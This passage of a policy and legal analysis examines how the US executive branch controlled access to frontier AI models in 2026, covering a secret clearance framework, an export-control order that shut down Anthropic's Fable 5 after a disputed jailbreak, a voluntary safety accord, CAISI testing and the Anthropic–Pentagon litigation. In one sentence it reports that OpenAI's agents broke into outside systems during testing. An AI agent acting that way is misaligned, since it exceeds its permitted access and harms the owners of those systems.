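The agencies finished the section 3 framework on time. On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. The administration didn't plan to publish the framework. Smaller labs were understandably unhappy, since they might one day have to follow rules that their largest competitors had seen and they hadn't.

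Most of what the public has learned since comes from a records lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list. One entry is a seven-page document, *Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*, dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.

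The other 28 entries are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that name trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". They run from June 25 to September 17. The government said it withheld them partly because the partners came from confidential customer lists that had reached the National Cyber Director's office.

The government's own description, written for a court case, is better evidence than CNBC's anonymous sources. It suggests that a company submits a list of customers and officials reply with the names they have cleared. OpenAI's word "shared" therefore seems too weak for the process as a whole, but "dictating" may be too strong, because the companies still seem to propose the names. Outsiders can't tell how often officials removed a name from a list, which would be the most useful thing to know.

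Officials were clearing partners before they wrote down the procedure. The first message went out the day before the GPT-5.6 preview and more than five weeks before the framework was ready.

### Reviews since August

The clearance messages continued for almost seven weeks after the date on the framework, so the process didn't end with GPT-5.6. Which models they concerned is secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as open questions which models the framework covers, who had access to the framework itself, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

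Launches since then offer only hints. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google introduced the model on October 1 by giving it to a select group of cyber defenders through its own Fairwind Program, with guardrails removed for those it had vetted. From the outside this looks like Glasswing in April, when Anthropic picked the partners alone, but it is equally consistent with officials clearing the names in private, as the new procedure intends. The last known clearance message came two weeks before the launch and could have concerned Argon or something else.

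Anthropic has been more open about the government's role in vetting newcomers to the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. That role has continued past the summer and become part of an ordinary application process.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the fall, the administration's public focus shifted from who gets access to models to how companies control them. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems during testing, and the company faced reports that it had dismissed internal warnings. On September 29, Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

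The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

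*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance, at the signing, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. That describes the accord fairly but fits the June 12 letter less well.

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on February 12, 2027. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to a White House account, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

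They did warn companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would not be tolerated, but without specifying what the government would do to a company that reported late. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. A disputed jailbreak had led to the June shutdown. A working reporting system might let officials and the developer examine the next jailbreak together before anyone withdraws a model.

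On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's promises (the White House now lists SpaceX where Basu listed xAI). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

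None of these deadlines concerns who gets a model or when. The accord did not change the August framework, so by December the administration had a public agreement about safety inside the companies and a secret one about access to their models.

### Is it de facto licensing?

Critics call the access process de facto licensing, meaning that it is voluntary on paper but companies treat it as required because refusing would cost them too much. The Center for American Progress makes the case at greatest length. It grants that no single step created a licensing regime and argues that the steps together did. The government now sets the standard a model has to meet, decides who may have it early, and tells companies when they can release it to everyone. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after watching Commerce take Anthropic's models off the market, and on this view every later request carries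 the same implied threat. (Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so they count as one critic. But Insurance Journal also reported, days after the June 12 letter, that the administration had moved to create exactly the licensing regime it had disclaimed.)

The administration says that participation is voluntary and that it doesn't approve releases. This defense is stronger than critics tend to admit. The June order does not require participation, and OpenAI, which had reason to complain, called its own case voluntary. The partners that officials cleared came from customer lists, and both known restrictions on release ended within three weeks.

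The administration and its critics disagree partly because they use "voluntary" differently. The administration means that a company would break no rule by declining, while critics doubt that a company could realistically decline. Both could be right, since a developer preparing a launch worth billions of dollars might be very foolish to go ahead even if it had no legal duty to wait.

Critics seem to overstate one point about June 12 when they say, as the Center for American Progress does, that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch, and the framework it might have defied didn't exist yet. The Center also concedes that the action may have been legitimate. The episode may have taught other developers that the government could take a model down on short notice for reasons it wouldn't explain.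 That risk gives them a motive to stay on good terms with officials, which is close to what the critics are worried about, but it isn't the same as a penalty for refusing.

The evidence of government control is strong for early access, because the government itself describes 28 messages clearing named partners. It is much weaker for public release, where it consists of one export control letter, one request to OpenAI and one reported green light, all from before the framework. Officials may have stopped deciding on public releases after July, or they may have continued in private.

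A developer could test whether the program is voluntary by declining a request and launching anyway, but none appears to have done so publicly. The seven pages dated July 31 might settle part of the argument sooner. If they attach any consequence to declining, or require clearance before a public launch, the program is licensing even by its written terms. If they do neither, the administration could rebut much of the criticism by publishing them.

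## What legal power does the federal executive have over access?

Even if the secret August framework tells developers to wait for clearance, the government would need a statute to enforce it. Congress hasn't written one for the purpose, so officials have to rely on laws on exports, defense production, foreign emergencies and government purchasing. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed these laws two years before the Fable 5 shutdown and deliberately included some that were unlikely to apply. It concluded that existing law could not support a comprehensive licensing system. Several of the laws can still support parts of one, mostly when foreigners are involved.

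### Export controls

The June 12 order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally works from a list of more than 3,000 items, including software and data, that exporters need a license to send to some or all countries. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

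In urgent cases, BIS can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a license for a particular export, with no public comment. BIS used one in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China and Russia. Commerce also sent one to Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review's essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the text of the letter that Bloomberg published on June 16.

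BIS can send these letters when it sees a risk that an export will serve a forbidden purpose, such as making chemical weapons or helping the military intelligence services of certain countries. Commerce cited the military-intelligence rule, which covers countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. But it told Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals of every country, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it. Commerce also cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits a new hacking model better, but the government still has to show that an export is taking place.

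### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The rule is workable in a laboratory, where the employer knows who has access to the blueprints.

The rule is much harder to apply to a public chatbot. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but a French student in Ohio would still have had access. Checking passports wouldn't have been enough either, because the rule treats permanent residents like citizens, so an Indian engineer with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 while a colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic couldn't sort its users this way, so the order became what Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls a "global kill switch".

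Commerce did not formally restrict any American's access. A developer that had already checked every user's citizenship and residency could have complied by closing some accounts. The power is therefore strongest against mass-market products and weakest against small, carefully vetted programs, even though the vetted programs offer the more dangerous versions.

### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the order depends on what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

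The government could argue instead that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory supports blocking dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also targeted the models rather than any particular kind of answer, as the Harvard essay points out.

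The remaining theory is that using the model is itself an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this stretches the rules considerably. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because nothing has been revealed yet. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone using Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

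Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs do this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. The rules don't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. The comparison seems right for a student asking for homework help, but less convincing for a lab that sends millions of carefully chosen prompts.

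Congress has also behaved as if there were a gap in the law. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that export controls have not traditionally covered hosted software. (It isn't conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have.)

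Some export lawyers think the government had a stronger legal case. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a reading under which the system worked as designed, because officials with very broad authority stopped a possible export first and left the technical dispute for later. That is a good argument for letting BIS act quickly, but it assumes there was an export to stop.

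Commerce might have done better to rely on another part of the regulations, which requires Americans to get a license before "supporting" certain foreign weapons programs or military intelligence operations. Bullock and colleagues note that the definition of support is extremely broad and includes services, so giving someone access to a model could sometimes qualify. Commerce would then not have to prove that any technology was transferred. It would still need a link to a forbidden use, and a ban on every foreign national plainly has no such link.

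### Where export controls fail as access policy

Whichever theory is right, export law does not let the government stop a developer from offering a model to US citizens and permanent residents. It also works badly for open-weight models. The regulations generally exempt "published" software, meaning software that anyone can get and pass on. A developer that posted its weights publicly might therefore escape a control that would bind a competitor offering a similar model behind a login, even though only the competitor could later withdraw its model. BIS could try to stop developers from posting weights, but that would raise First Amendment questions.

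The rules also don't tell officials how dangerous a model must be to justify restricting it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests. Officials could ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that existing models don't, or they could act whenever a model has a sensitive capability at all. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 relied on the first test, because other public models could find the same flaws. The second test covers far more models but is easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer worries that agencies short of technical staff will drift toward the second test for that reason, without ever announcing a choice.

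### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act applies even when no foreigners are involved, so it is the more obvious source of power over a domestic release. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president direct industry for the "national defense," a term that now includes protecting critical infrastructure. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, so any use now depends on a later extension.

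Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI apparently relied on it to make developers of powerful models report on their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. Another president could revive the reporting duty, and the government would then learn what a model can do but gain no say over its release.

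Critics of Biden's AI order said the Defense Production Act was meant to promote production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues did not find this a convincing objection to requiring test reports, because safety testing is a normal part of making a sophisticated product. The objection would be stronger against an order to keep a finished model off the market.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government put its own contracts ahead of other orders, as it did for masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agency might use this power to get a model before other customers. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, though no president has used that power since the end of the Cold War. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that meet its safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different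 work. Bullock and colleagues call this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act and think it unlikely.

Section 708 is less dramatic but may be more useful. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defense if they face antitrust suits for carrying them out. Without that defense, competing developers could be accused of acting as a cartel if they agreed to delay a release or follow the same rules for early access. Bullock and colleagues suggest that such cooperation could support a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". That regime would still depend on every important developer agreeing to join.

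### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The president could easily meet the foreign-threat requirement for AI models that can hack. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Biden relied on that emergency in his 2023 AI order, which called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies.

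IEEPA avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what counts as an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so officials would not have to show that a chatbot user had received technology. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could require developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, which would amount to a partial licensing system.

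However, the act exempts "information" and "informational materials", and a model's answers look a lot like information. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers weights. The act also doesn't reach most domestic access, because a sale by a US company to a US customer normally has no foreign element for the president to regulate. A related measure, Executive Order 13873, deals with foreign adversaries exploiting American communications technology. The Harvard essay calls it an even worse fit, because the order's drafters had imports in mind.

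Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 might apply to AI within the United States. It lets the president seize or shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and on some readings those include computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to use it for AI. Even if those readings are correct, the power to seize or shut down machines in an emergency would not help the government decide which hospital gets a model first.

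### Buying and refusing to buy

The government has much clearer authority over its own purchases. An agency can make testing or particular safeguards a condition of a contract, and a developer can turn the contract down. Bullock and colleagues thought the government was reasonably likely to use contract conditions this way. Its influence depends on how much the developer wants the business.

The executive can also widen access by buying it. In section 2(c) of the June order, Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is one of the few ways the executive can help defenders whom a developer has overlooked, but it can spend only money Congress has already appropriated.

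Supply-chain statutes let agencies keep a supplier out of government systems. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Pentagon's national security systems, and section 4713 of title 41 applies to federal agencies more generally. Both target the risk that someone will sabotage or subvert a product the government relies on, not the risk that the public will misuse it, so they are a poor fit for access decisions. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which Rozenshtein called legally dubious, did not stop the company from launching Fable 5 to the public in June while it fought the Pentagon in court.

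### CAISI

CAISI has the most relevant civilian expertise of any part of the government, but the least power. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shifted its mandate toward national security and foreign AI. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

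CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets CAISI test for capabilities that refusals could otherwise hide. The agreements don't let CAISI block a release, and a developer can withdraw.

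CAISI also lacks a secure legal basis. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that CAISI is neither authorized by statute nor appropriately funded. A future administration could change CAISI's job or close it without asking Congress to repeal a law.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, gives the usual figure for CAISI's budget, $15 million. IFP, another Washington think tank, calculated that figure by adding CAISI's $10 million appropriation for 2026 to part of a temporary $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Without the loan, CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a basic version of its work and $84 million to do everything in the administration's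 AI Action Plan. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, in a request it prepared before the release of Mythos Preview.

CAISI could at least influence decisions by publishing what it found. For example, its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek warned businesses about security weaknesses in models they might otherwise have adopted. But administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a June 9 Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked two White House officials in a letter later that month to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but argued that outside researchers and companies also benefit from seeing the government's results.

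The pause outlasted the order's deadlines. In November CAISI was still not publishing and had no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people quoted feared that this would let politics influence the findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but secrecy makes the political risk harder to assess because outsiders can't compare what the testers found with what officials then did.

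CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, but they don't work together as a system. CAISI evaluates models but can't restrict them, while BIS can impose restrictions without any evaluation. Hoefer notes that no published standard connects a test result to a consequence. The US government examined Fable 5 before its launch, but Commerce later acted on another company's report of a jailbreak. According to Sexton, the officials who received that report had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

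### What an executive order adds

An executive order can only direct how agencies use powers they already have. Biden's reporting requirement could bind developers only because it was issued under the Defense Production Act. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 cites no specific statute for its frontier-model program. It refers only to the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws", and agencies must carry it out consistently with existing law.

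The order would therefore not create a licensing requirement even without the disclaimer in section 3(c). It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company left off a list of trusted partners can't sue under the order itself.

Officials can often get what they want even with a weak legal case, because lawsuits are slow. A company might be confident that using a chatbot isn't an export and still lose weeks of sales before a judge agreed. That risk gives officials leverage in negotiations if they can impose restrictions overnight. One lawsuit against the June restrictions, brought by Legion Legaltech, had been on file for only a week when Commerce lifted them.

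Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that, in the days before the June 12 letter, the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its new models, according to an official who spoke to Axios. David Sacks gave a similar account. In Rozenshtein's summary of it, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order followed as a last resort. These accounts make the order look more like a consequence of refusing than Anthropic's cooperation with testing would suggest. They don't prove that officials meant to punish the company, since officials may have sincerely thought the model was dangerous.

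Developers can also come under pressure to take part without any threat. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June that voluntary programs with broad participation tend to become a standard of care. If a developer skips the review and a criminal then uses its model to hack a bank, the bank's lawyers will ask why the developer skipped a check that all its main competitors went through. After a few years, a developer might treat the review as compulsory even under a president with no interest in enforcing it.

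Compliance of this kind gives the executive influence over decisions that no statute assigns to it. The formal powers are much patchier:

| Power | Whether and when to release in the US | Who gets access first | Form and safeguards | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | None over citizens and permanent residents | Can exclude foreign nationals, if use is an export | Conditions on foreign access only | Foreign access only, though a company may shut off everyone |
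| Defense Production Act, if in force | Only through an untested use of the allocation power | Might put government orders first | Can require test reports | No clear power |
| IEEPA | None over purely domestic sales | Can exclude foreign customers | Might require tests before foreign sales | Foreign access only |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Might shut down computers in an emergency | None | None | Might shut down computers in an emergency |
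| Contracts and supply-chain statutes | Only if the developer accepts it as a contract term | Can buy access for agencies and some others | Can set terms for what the government buys | Government systems and contracts only |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Joint choice, if the developer takes part | None | None |
| CAISI agreements | None | Access for its own testers, by consent | Advice only | None |

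## What can the courts review?

A company that thinks officials have exceeded one of these powers can ask a federal judge to stop them. It would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets a court set aside an agency's final action if the agency lacked authority, skipped a required procedure, or acted arbitrarily, for example by giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A company can also argue that officials violated the Constitution. Both routes have gaps, and the APA's biggest is export controls, the power Commerce used against Fable 5.

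### Who could sue

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer has standing almost automatically if the government orders it to withdraw a model.

Customers have a harder time suing the government because the developer cuts off their access, so they must show that the government's action predictably led the developer to do so. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that bound only carmakers, because the rules would predictably reduce fuel sales. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have made a similar argument, since Anthropic shut it down in direct response to Commerce's letter.

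It would be harder to sue over an informal request like the one OpenAI received. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued federal officials, alleging that they had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court ruled that the users could not sue because they hadn't shown that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals. OpenAI attributed the phased launch of GPT-5.6 partly to the model's capabilities, so government lawyers could similarly argue that a customer hadn't shown that the request caused the phased launch.

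An applicant refused early access is in the weakest position. If the developer turned it down, there is no government decision to review. If officials removed its name from a list, it could argue that it had lost a fair chance to compete, which courts accept as an injury. But it would first have to learn of the removal, and the government has withheld all 28 messages that clear partners by name.

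Courts normally dismiss even a strong lawsuit once the action it challenges has ended, and Commerce lifted its restrictions after 18 days. Courts make an exception when the government might do the same thing again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man keep challenging his place on the no-fly list after the FBI had taken him off it. A developer could try this argument after a short shutdown.

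### The export control exemption

Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic therefore couldn't have used the APA to challenge the June 12 letter as arbitrary, even though that is an obvious argument against a letter that gives no specific reason.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite the exemption. They can also hear claims that officials acted entirely outside the statute, which lawyers call *ultra vires* claims, but these rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce couldn't restrict exports to it over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the restrictions. The company had to show that Commerce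 had violated a clear and specific command in the statute, and a debatable reading wasn't enough.

This makes the legal argument over whether using a chatbot counts as an export much less useful to a developer. Anthropic could lose even if it has the better reading of the regulations, because the government's reading isn't clearly forbidden.

Anthropic might do better with a claim under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's labeling of Hesai, a lidar manufacturer, as a "Chinese military company". It held that the government must normally notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond before applying such a label. The government can skip these steps if it shows a particular need for urgency. Officials would claim urgency for a model that can hack, but they would have to explain why they couldn't wait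 a few days for the company's response.

Secrecy makes all of these claims harder to pursue. Judges can read classified evidence privately, so the company has to guess what it must rebut. One of the supply-chain statutes also bars federal courts from reviewing certain actions when the government limits disclosure of its decision. Lawfare argues that there are several ways around this bar and that it may apply only to the decision to keep information secret.

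### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The closest test of these rules began as a contract dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

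On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to his demands, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

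Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal paperwork followed on March 3 and relied on both supply-chain statutes, sections 3252 and 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under section 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in California.

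In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. Her First Amendment ruling depended on Anthropic showing that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Much of the proof came from the Pentagon's memo, in which Undersecretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

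The government then had to show that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had kept quiet, and it couldn't. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that the designation didn't fit section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She read the section as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also found a due process violation, partly because Anthropic could have corrected officials if they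 had raised this concern beforehand. The Pentagon conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

Lin ruled for Anthropic but rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The ruling changed little at first. A week later, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The D.C. Circuit hadn't yet ruled on the other designation.

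On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision against Anthropic, 2–1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product. The majority read "manipulate" to mean only arranging, operating or controlling something skillfully, with no bad motive required. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. The majority also held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

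Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority had treated openly negotiated contract terms as a form of manipulation. The dissent's reading seems better, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes. But the list also includes "extract data", which doesn't necessarily involve malice, so the majority's reading isn't absurd.

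The different wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the majority also found no constitutional violation. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech. Lin had considered and rejected that explanation for the same dispute.

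Supporters of the government think Lin asked too much of the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty an essential supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors from buying the same supplier's software for unrelated work.

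On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon skipped the notice the statute requires. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably grant it, since it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

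### What the rulings mean for access

Both rulings concern what the government may buy and from whom, and neither decides whether it can stop a developer from offering a model to the public. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, officials will have more leverage in contract negotiations, because an agency could treat a developer's usage restrictions as a supply chain risk.

Lin's ruling is more useful on informal pressure. Government lawyers argued that she should disregard Hegseth's post about contractors because he obviously lacked the authority to issue such an order. She held that the post was a final agency action anyway, because it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and had consequences for companies that ignored it. A developer could use the same reasoning to challenge a blunt message from a cabinet secretary.

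The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would be harder to apply to the GPT-5.6 request, which came from two White House offices. The APA doesn't cover the president, and it has limited reach over White House offices that mainly advise him. OpenAI also described its compliance as voluntary, which would make it hard to argue later that the request was an order.

A developer could bring a retaliation claim even against an export order, because the claim rests on the Constitution. The developer would need evidence that officials were punishing its speech. By the administration's account, Anthropic refused in June to fix a jailbreak or withdraw its model, and a refusal to withdraw a product isn't obviously speech. If other courts follow the D.C. Circuit in separating what a company says from what it refuses to do, a claim based on that kind of refusal would probably fail.

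The cases also suggest that judges will hesitate to restore access in an emergency. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the risk to Anthropic, which it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Lin agreed that the government deserves deference on national security but required an articulable reason to suspect sabotage. For a model that can hack, officials could usually give some reason, so a court would have to decide how closely to examine it.

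### Is a model speech?

Anthropic's speech claim concerned what it had said about its model. A developer could also argue that the model itself is speech. If that is right, the government would need a stronger justification to block its release. Requiring permission before release would also raise the long-standing objection to prior restraints, which prevent speech instead of penalizing it afterward.

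The best precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as an export that required a license. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the code was expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the decision doesn't bind anyone.

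*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also recognized that code makes machines do things, and that the government can regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

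Model weights are a harder case than source code because people can't learn from them by reading them, as programmers do with code. In that respect, weights are closer to a compiled program. But researchers study weights to understand how models work, and they share research by publishing them. A court following *Junger* might therefore protect the publication of weights while still letting the government restrict a model because of its hacking capabilities.

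A hosted model raises a different issue because its answers look like speech, but no person composed them. A developer could cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive. Training a model to answer in a certain way also involves choices. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. Users may have a simpler argument, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

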